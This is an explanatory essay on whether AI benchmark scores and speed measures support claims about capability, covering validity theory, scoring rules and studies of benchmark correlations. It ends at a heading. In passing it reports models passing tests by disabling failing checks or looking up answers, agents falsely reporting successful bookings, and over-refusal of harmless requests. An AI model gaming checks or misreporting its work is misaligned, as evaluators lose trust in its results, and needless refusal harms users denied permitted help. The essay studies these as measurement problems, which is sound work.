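# Validity of Benchmark-Based Measures of AI Capability and Speed

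## What do benchmarks and timing tests measure, and what does validity mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers give the same tasks to many AI systems and publish each system's average score. A timing test measures how long a system takes to reply, how long a person needs for a task, or how long work takes with and without AI help. These numbers describe behaviour under particular conditions, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether a system can reason or how quickly the technology is improving. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports drawing the broader conclusion from the number.

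Purchasing, regulation, safety assessments and forecasts depend on that step. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation practice can inform. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the set-up), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, prioritises measurements that inform judgements about dangerous autonomy. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from the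 research group Epoch AI, proposes tests of AI doing AI research as a leading indicator of runaway growth in capability.

### From speech recognition to language models

In the 1960s, computer buyers ran benchmark programs on rival machines before choosing one, according to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates machine-learning benchmarks to the late 1950s but says they caught on only in the late 1980s. In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested a statistical speech-recognition system against a rule-based one. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, specified 100 recorded sentences and counted a sentence as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. Pallett also asked for response times. In a side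 test with live speakers, the systems got through three to five sentences in half an hour. The statistical system won narrowly, then easily the following year. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit the contests with deciding between approaches after qualitative debate had failed to. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links the 1987 result to the start of an "AI winter", a collapse in funding. Koch and Peterson say the winter came first and benchmarking then gave sponsors a way to resume funding. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the same order, which looks right.

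ImageNet, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, had a similar effect on computer vision. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that a neural network named AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up, and that nearly all entrants used networks of this kind by 2014. The 2015 winner got 3.57% wrong, against roughly 5% for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Tests for language models have followed the same pattern. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted unusually long, but Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* now calls it saturated, meaning that the top models all score too high for the test to separate them. Many newer benchmarks give a model tools and a longer task, such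 as fixing a bug in real software.

### How a benchmark run works

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, illustrates the parts of a benchmark. Each item, or single task, is a report of a problem in popular open-source Python software. The tester turns the item into a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The model answers with a change to the software's code. To score the answer, the tester runs the software's own automatic checks. The scoring rule is that an answer passes only if the checks that used to fail now succeed and no other check breaks. The benchmark score is the share of items that pass. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that models went from 40% to above 80% on this benchmark within a year.

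A language model on its own only produces text. To open files and run code, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Scores on such tasks therefore depend on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise them with no change to the model. Published tables often mix results from different scaffolds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, draws partly on results from outside evaluators, who generally did not use the same scaffold for every model.

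Scoring rules can also pass bad answers or fail good ones. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may report a successful booking when no reservation exists, so the tester should check the airline's database. On one flight-booking item, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but its answer was scored as wrong.

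Models vary from one attempt to the next, so careful testers run each item several times. With *n* items and *k* attempts at each, and with *x* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the usual score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a model attempts each of a benchmark's four items four times. It passes one item every time, another three times, another once and the last never. The pass rates are 100%, 75%, 25% and 0%, so the average score is 50%. If the tester instead counts an item as solved when at least one attempt passes, the same attempts give 75%. If all four attempts must pass, they give 25%. None of these is the single correct score. A programmer who can check several proposals and keep the best may care about the 75%, while a company whose customers get one reply each has more reason to look at the 25%.

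A score of 50% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the results or completion times of people who attempted the same tasks. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, used human error rates as a baseline and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors on clear recordings of people reading aloud, even after a decade of what Lippmann called dramatic advances. A baseline also depends on which people are chosen. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it comes mostly from skilled professionals whom METR hires to do each task as quickly as they can. They have no prior familiarity with the project, and METR warns that someone who already knew it would probably need less time.

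### Four quantities that people call speed

Running speed is how fast a system produces output. Users notice latency, which is the wait for a reply or for the first part of one. Operators also care about throughput, which is the total output per second across all users. Speed and correctness are separate measurements, since a model can answer quickly and be wrong. Anthropic suggests logging timings alongside the pass-or-fail result.

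METR's time horizon measures task difficulty. METR sorts tasks by how long human experts take to complete them, then estimates the task length at which a given AI agent would succeed half the time. For an agent running on GPT-5, this was about two hours and 17 minutes of human working time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

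Speed-up is how many times faster people work with AI than without it:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{time without AI}}{\text{time with AI}}$$

Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report without AI. With AI, the draft arrives in two minutes and the analyst spends 40 more checking and repairing it, so the speed-up is 60/42, or about 1.4. If the model were ten times faster, the draft would arrive in 12 seconds, but the speed-up would rise only to about 1.5, because nearly all of the remaining time is the analyst's. Researchers therefore can't infer the speed-up from a model's running speed or its time horizon. They have to time people working with and without AI.

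The pace of progress is how fast capability improves across successive models. Epoch AI tracks it with a capability index, a single number for each model estimated from scores on many benchmarks, and checks whether the index is rising faster. Progress can be rapid even when each new model takes longer to answer than the last, because newer models may solve harder problems by reasoning for longer.

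A headline that AI has become "twice as fast" could mean that it replies in half the time, that it can complete tasks twice as long, that staff using it finish their work in half the time, or that yearly gains in capability have doubled. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

### Validity belongs to a reading

Specialists in educational and psychological testing, who have debated validity for much longer than AI researchers have, mostly treat it as a property of how test scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. Their professional standards define it as how well theory and evidence back up a particular reading of the scores, given what people plan to use the test for. The same benchmark score can therefore support one interpretation well and another hardly at all. *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (Bandalos, 2018)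 quotes this definition and adds that no definition satisfies everyone in the field. The standards' chapter on *Validity* explains that testers validate an interpretation by building the case for and against it.

Validity differs from reliability, which is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. A stopwatch that adds ten seconds to every time is perfectly reliable, since it shows 70 seconds for every 60-second run. But the conclusion "this run took 70 seconds" is false every time, and repeating the measurement doesn't correct the error. The same watch can still support other conclusions. If one runner takes 30 seconds and another takes 60, it shows 40 and 70, and the conclusion "the first runner won by 30 seconds" is correct because the error cancels. The watch can't be used to work out how many times faster the first runner was, since 70 divided by 40 is 1.75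 and the correct answer is 2.

Benchmarks can have faults of this kind. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The audit found a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the automatic check looks in one particular place. An agent that habitually saves its scripts somewhere else will fail on every attempt. This error need not cancel when testers compare two models, because another model may happen to save its scripts in the expected place.

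Now take a single result: a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Three readings of it are common, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is "It solves 80% of these items." To support it, a tester needs repeated attempts, a sound scoring rule and a record of the scaffold and settings, and must also rule out cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ways models have scored without doing the task, including looking up answers online and disabling the checks that their code fails. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to tell whether they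 differ in generalized accuracy.

The claim "it can program" is broader than either of NIST's quantities. Questions similar to those in SWE-bench Verified are still repairs to popular Python software, and programming also includes designing new systems, working in other languages and writing code that colleagues can maintain. Supporting the claim first requires a definition of programming. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and found that about half of the papers gave no clear definition of what they set out to measure. The claim also requires evidence from tasks that cover the missing parts of programming and that the model did not see in training. MirrorCode provides some of this evidence. In MirrorCode, models build large software packages from scratch, and Epoch AI reports that they do nearly as well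 in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. This is evidence of a general skill, though the tasks are set in a highly structured form that everyday programming often lacks.

"It can replace a programmer" is a claim about a whole job. It might be true of a particular model and a particular job, but the 80% score is weak evidence for it. METR's reasons for caution about its own coding tasks also apply here. The tasks suit a newcomer with no background, whereas an employee knows the project and its history. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no automatic check can score, and METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. Tests on real work give better evidence. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, takes projects from freelancing sites and has people compare the AI's work with a human professional's.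 But these projects are separate commissions, so they leave out the months of shifting requests that a job involves. An employer with a vacancy would learn more from giving the system the work for a few months, and counting the hours colleagues spend supervising and correcting it, than from another ten points on the benchmark.

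## How is a benchmark's validity judged?

A tester can count the items a model passes but cannot directly observe its reasoning or mathematical ability. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, and have argued for seventy years about what would show that a test measures them. The ability or property a test is designed to measure is its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. Psychologists have three main accounts of construct validity, and a benchmark's designer would have to collect different evidence under each.

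### Three accounts of construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the network account in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things, and they called these relations a nomological network. A network for reasoning might state that good reasoners tend to have good working memory (the capacity to hold several things in mind at once) and to do well at continuing number sequences, and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these relations. A benchmark's designer would therefore write down the network first, build tests of the other abilities in it, and run many models through all the tests to see whether the correlations match the predictions.

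Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane developed the argument-based account of validity. In this account, the tester states the conclusion they want to draw from a score and how they intend to use it, lists the assumptions needed to get from the score to that conclusion and use, and looks for evidence on each assumption. The professional standards' definition of validity belongs to this tradition. For example, a bank using a coding benchmark to choose a model for maintaining its payment software would need evidence that the benchmark items resemble its own code and that the automatic checks catch the kinds of error it wants to avoid. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of validity, so the bank would have to consider what happens to customers if the chosen model breaks something.

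Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed the causal account in 2004. It requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. For a reasoning benchmark to meet them, reasoning would have to exist inside models, and differences in it would have to cause the differences in their scores. A tester might look for the parts of a model responsible for reasoning, switch them off, and check that scores fall on reasoning items but not on others.

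The accounts can disagree about the same benchmark. A reasoning test might rank models much as other reasoning tests do and predict which models will plan delivery routes well, even though nobody knows how the models reach their answers. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would be fairly satisfied with the test. Kane's approach would support using it to choose a route planner. Borsboom would say that nobody has yet shown it to be valid.

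### Freiesleben's case for the network account

The philosopher Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Interpretability research, which tries to find the internal parts of a model that produce its behaviour, has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition or recalling facts about Paris. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop talking about measuring models' abilities, as a strict causal theorist might propose, because talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

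Critics object that the argument-based account leaves the construct vague. Under this account, a tester must support the claim "this model reasons well" but gets little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a nomological network.

Borsboom also objected to networks because few psychological terms have enough well-established relations to fix their meaning. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are sparse for a practical reason. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running another benchmark on the same models is easy. For reasoning, Freiesleben proposes starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Designers would build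 a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and compare its correlations with those in the theory. Freiesleben argues that a human theory is a sensible start because people who hear that a model "reasons" will take the word in its human sense.

Running more benchmarks solves only part of Borsboom's problem, though, because researchers calculate these correlations across test-takers, and extra benchmarks don't add any. Researchers studying people can recruit thousands of separate individuals, but the leading models come from a small number of developers, who use similar methods and overlapping training text. If newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, then nearly every pair of benchmarks will correlate, including pairs that should be independent according to the network. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies correlation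 tests of this general kind to 56 benchmarks.

Applying a theory of human abilities to models also risks assuming that their abilities are related in the same way. Freiesleben cites studies in which models did very well at reasoning and badly at working memory, which the human theory would not lead one to expect. Either the tests or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. Researchers who follow that advice too closely might rework their tests until the scores look human, and never discover that abilities are related differently in models. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may differ from the human one. A safer rule would be to suspect a test when it disagrees with other tests of the same ability, and to suspect the theory when several independent tests agree but contradict it.

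Even a perfect match would not establish validity, because benchmarks can correlate when they share an irrelevant demand, such as a strict answer format that weaker models get wrong. Borsboom and colleagues wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that the causal structure, if present, should produce correlations, so a match is at least a necessary condition. This condition can fail when every model scores close to 100%, because the scores then differ too little to correlate, whatever the models can do.

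The causal account may have better prospects with models than with people, because researchers can copy a model, disable part of it and repeat the test, which nobody can do with a human brain. Interpretability's limited results reflect the current state of research and could change.

Freiesleben's argument is most convincing for claims that use a word like "reasoning", because such a claim means little until someone specifies what reasoning includes and what it is associated with. Many decisions don't depend on such a word. An accountant choosing a model to fill in tax forms can check whether models with higher scores fill in more forms correctly, and good evidence that they do would be enough, even without an agreed definition of reasoning. So it makes sense to state the claim first, as Kane would, and then build a network if the claim needs one.

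### From a concept to a number

A benchmark's designer makes several decisions before any model answers a question, and each can introduce a fault. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, sort these decisions into four levels, adapting a scheme by political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Their main example is a test of how much demeaning text about social groups a system produces.

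The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text. The systematised concept is the explicit definition the designers choose. They might pick particular groups, list patterns such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and define the score as the total number of times these patterns occur. The measurement instrument is what the testers use to find that number, such as trained annotators, written guidelines and a procedure for adding up the counts. The measurements are the numbers they get when they apply the instrument to a sample of the system's output.

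Separating the levels makes it easier to see what a critic objects to. Someone with a disability might point out that the list omits the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". That is a fault in the systematised concept, which better annotator training won't correct. If a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total, only the instrument needs fixing. Wallach and colleagues add that people who know nothing about machine learning can debate a written concept, but few of them could examine a scoring program.

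Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who were given only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation counts. Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem. The MATH paper refers to "problem-solving abilities", while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's possible contributions to mathematical research. Both are reasonable things to test, but a model could do well at one and poorly at the other, and either result would be reported as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

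In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with an existing benchmark and ask what claims it can support, because anyone reading a published score has to work with the tests that exist. They list the kinds of evidence that might connect a score to a claim. The table below applies their list to a hypothetical hospital that uses a benchmark of written medical questions to choose a model.

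| Kind of evidence | General question | The hospital's question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover what the claim covers? | Do the questions include the complaints that patients bring? |
| Criterion: predictive | Do scores forecast a later outcome? | Do higher-scoring models make fewer mistakes on the wards next year? |
| Criterion: concurrent | Do scores agree with an accepted measure taken now? | Do scores agree with a licensing exam that the same models sit this week? |
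| Construct: structural | Do the parts of the test relate to each other as the theory says? | Do diagnosis questions form one group and treatment questions another? |
| Construct: convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | Do other tests of medical knowledge rank the models similarly? |
| Construct: discriminant | Do scores differ from tests of other abilities? | Is the ranking different from that on a plain reading test? |
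| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does it hold when patients describe symptoms in their own words? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Do developers neglect bedside manner because the test ignores it? |

A claim rarely needs all of these kinds of evidence in equal strength. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which a tester can't. For example, the claim that a model correctly answers the questions in a particular textbook is about a criterion. If the benchmark measures the same criterion as the claim, content and external evidence matter most. If it measures a different one, the tester also needs criterion evidence to show that success on the two is correlated. A claim about a construct such as reasoning also needs structural, convergent and discriminant evidence.

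### What a perfect olympiad score supports

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). In this yearly contest, secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems. Salaudeen and colleagues had already used olympiad problems as their running example. Their question of how much can be concluded from a score is sharpest when the score is perfect.

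**"It solves olympiad problems."** This is a claim about a criterion, and the contest measures it directly. Fresh problems, written for that year, are good protection against a system having seen the answers in training. The weakness is that there are only six of them. If a system solves each problem with probability *p*, and the problems are independent, its chance of a perfect paper is

$$P(\text{perfect paper}) = p^6$$

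With *p* = 0.9 this is about 0.53, so a system that fails one olympiad problem in ten would still get full marks more often than not. Results from more exam papers would narrow the range, and one or two more, with the usual record of attempts, tools and settings, would make the claim secure.

**"It is good at mathematics."** Salaudeen and colleagues first consider whether a model that does well on olympiad problems can also answer linear algebra questions from a university textbook. They consider the inference reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques. That overstates the overlap, since the olympiad's organisers choose problems that students can solve without university courses. The inference is probably right anyway, but it needs criterion evidence. A tester could give many models both sets of questions and see whether olympiad scores predict textbook scores.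 The sample would have to include models that did badly at the olympiad, because perfect scores alone can't show whether higher olympiad scores go with higher textbook scores. For a claim this narrow, it would be quicker to test a model on the textbook questions directly.

"Mathematics" covers far more than textbook exercises, so the claim needs a systematised concept before anyone can test it. Mathematicians also check other people's proofs, model physical systems, invent definitions and decide which questions are worth a year's work. Olympiad problems come from a few areas, and their setters know that each has a reasonably short solution. Content evidence would have to come from tasks that cover the rest. For research ability, a correct proof of an open problem would be far more direct evidence than any exam mark, and the answer could not have been in the training data.

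People readily infer general mathematical ability from an olympiad score because the inference usually holds for teenagers. A student with full marks has almost certainly mastered the ordinary school syllabus along the way. That link between abilities comes from how people learn, so testers have to establish it separately for models.

The evidence needed to support the claim that a system can reason depends heavily on the definition of "reason". If it means that the system sometimes produces a valid, new multi-step argument, then a proof that earns full marks on a new problem is already strong evidence, and a sceptic who rejects it should say what else the word requires. Most people mean something broader. Salaudeen and colleagues mention common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking as parts of human reasoning that olympiad problems barely test. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll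 theory, reasoning includes planning and drawing general rules from examples as well as deduction.

To support that broader claim, a tester would need good results on non-mathematical tasks, such as untangling a legal dispute or planning around a late change. Convergent evidence would show that models that do well at the olympiad also tend to do well on these tasks. Discriminant evidence would have to distinguish reasoning from recall. Wallach and colleagues cite research in which models scored higher on mathematical tasks when particular numbers appeared more often in their training data, though that frequency should make no difference to someone who is reasoning. Borsboom would also want to know whether the same internal process produces the olympiad proofs and the answers to the other tasks.

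### What benchmark papers usually provide

Few benchmark papers offer this much evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The papers covered 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced the set to 2,189, and screening by the language model GPT-4o mini reduced it to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

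Two reviewers each read 46 of the papers, chosen at random. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might get somewhat different percentages. The sample also leaves out everything after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

About 22% of the papers did not define what they measured. Among those that did, Bean and colleagues judged 48% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly 59% of all the papers therefore either gave no definition or used a contested one. A contested definition is a much smaller fault than a missing one, since a reader can at least see what the authors meant and disagree.

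In 12% of the benchmarks, all the items came from convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get. Another 27% used it for some items. Bean and colleagues show the risk with AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict its accuracy on problems with harder numbers. Only 16% of the papers used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare models. About 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

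Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the construct, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only the construct, by checking whether things like answer format affect the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
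5. Prepare for contamination, which is the presence of test items or answers in training data, by checking for it and keeping some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons that have to do with the construct.
8. Explain why the tasks and scoring are a good way to measure the construct, and what they have to do with real uses.

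Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The paper that introduced GSM8K did well on several points: it used newly written problems, explained that the difficulty came from reading comprehension as well as logic, and compared models over repeated runs. It did not analyse the errors, and no items were held back. Models later did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that readers should be more careful when treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

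Error analysis seems the most useful method on the list for the effort it takes. A convincing nomological network needs many tests and many models, but a designer can read fifty wrong answers in an afternoon. If half of them contain correct working and a misplaced unit, the benchmark is partly a test of formatting, and the designer knows what to fix.

### The scoring rule is part of the construct

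Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching, which requires an answer to match the expected one, for at least some of their scoring. On a mathematics test, exact matching gives full credit to a lucky guess, while an olympiad marker would want the proof, so the two scoring rules measure different abilities even when the problems are identical.

On factual questions, exact matching also scores "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer the same, at zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed *AA-Omniscience* to separate the two. Its questions have short, precise answers and cover subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt states that not answering is better than being wrong. Another language model marks each response as correct, partly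 correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Out of *N* questions, let *c* be the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Jackson and colleagues then calculate three scores:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{N-c}\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The index combines the two by subtracting a point for every wrong answer. Accuracy and the index reward different behaviour. Always guessing maximises accuracy, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Under the index, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

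For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and revised faulty ones. The results for three leading models come from its October 2026 announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The announcement does not give the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 or the shares of wrong answers, but these can be calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
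|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three models, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best index score. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Opus would lead by about seven points. The two would tie if the penalty were around 0.6 of the credit for a correct answer, and the index uses a penalty of 1. That choice is a judgement about what matters to users. Someone brainstorming quiz questions, who will look everything up afterwards, might set the penalty near zero, while a pharmacist checking a dose would want it far above 1.

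The pattern continued the next month, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, with a hallucination rate of 59%. This rate leaves out every question the model got right, so the share of Astra's answers that are false is much lower. Opus's rate of 50%, for example, means about one wrong answer for every six questions asked.

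Penalising errors can also reward a model for declining to answer. A model that refused every question would get an index of 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth out of the 36 models they first tested, because nearly all the others scored below zero. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its current methods, counts the two parts separately in the firm's overall ranking of models, with accuracy worth 10% of the total and the avoidance of hallucination worth 5%. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero and so receive the full 5%. No leading model behaves like that, but a developer seeking a better rank could train a model to decline more often without teaching it any new facts.

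## Do tests with the same label measure the same ability?

HELM, a large benchmark collection from Stanford University, classifies both GSM8K and HellaSwag as tests of reasoning. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, while in HellaSwag a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage. If both measure the same ability, they should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a test of something else, such as knowledge (discriminant validity). Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out both checks for psychological tests in 1959.

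Suppose a tester gives many models two reasoning tests and a knowledge test, then compares the rankings using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Pair of tests | Outcome that supports the labels | Outcome that does not |
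|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A and reasoning B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning A and knowledge | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning B and knowledge | 0.35 | 0.79 |

The reasoning tests agree equally well in both columns, so checking only convergent validity would reveal no difference between the columns. In the right-hand column, though, the knowledge test agrees with a reasoning test as closely as another reasoning test does. Those scores may still measure something real, but they don't justify calling it reasoning.

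### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues made this comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmark papers describe their aims in inconsistent terms, so the researchers grouped benchmarks with similar aims and labelled each group. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The seven safety labels included bias, refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones).

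The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before comparing the rest. Four of them no longer separated the models well. On the other four, the ranking of three models differed from HELM's published results, mostly because models gave answers in a form the scoring program could not match. The prompt for bAbI, one of these last four, called for a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items needed two words. On those 52, 47 of the 53 models scored zero.

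Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks generally correlated with one another, regardless of label. Summarisation was the exception. Without it, the average correlation between two benchmarks with the same capability label was the same, to two decimal places, as the average between two with different labels. The right-hand column of the invented table illustrates this pattern.

Safety benchmarks that shared a label correlated less with each other than capability benchmarks did, by 0.29 on average, and pairs labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero. Because a word like "bias" may cover several properties that have little to do with each other, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. A buyer who reads that a model is "low in bias" needs to know which benchmark the claim comes from.

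Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that were good at declining harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless ones. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because refusal benchmarks could not detect excessive caution, and this result suggests that separate benchmarks were needed.

The test set-up may have made reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. Desai and colleagues told models to answer most multiple-choice questions with only a letter, and normally capped answers at five tokens (words or parts of words). This left most models no room to work through a problem in writing, which is how many models reason best. The finding is therefore better supported for quick answers than for answers that models work out at length.

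### One ability or two?

A ranking reduces a model's performance on a whole benchmark to a single position. To use the individual answers as well, Desai and colleagues turned to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from patterns of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the probability that model *m* answers item *i* correctly depends only on the gap between the model's ability, $\theta_m$, and the item's difficulty, $b_i$:

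$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and about 27% if it is one unit below. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers, so an item that few models get right is rated as difficult. More elaborate versions also estimate each item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Fluid Benchmarking* (2025), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, estimates both difficulty and discrimination for items from six well-known benchmarks.

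The one-parameter formula uses the same ability value for a model on every item. Desai and colleagues used that assumption to compare pairs of benchmarks. For each pair, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether they were correct, first with one ability per model across both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, estimating them separately should raise the AUC.

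| Benchmarks in the pair | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating two benchmarks as measures of separate abilities helped slightly less when one was labeled reasoning and the other knowledge than when both were labeled reasoning. Again, the labels did not show which benchmarks measure different abilities.

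The gain for refusal paired with over-refusal is much larger, but it doesn't prove that two traits are involved. A single trait, caution, would raise a model's refusal score and lower its over-refusal score. The one-ability formula can't represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, so it would predict badly even if caution explained everything. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks when they paired them with capability benchmarks. The correlation is only −0.42, so caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could be a good part of it.

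### When tests agree for the wrong reason

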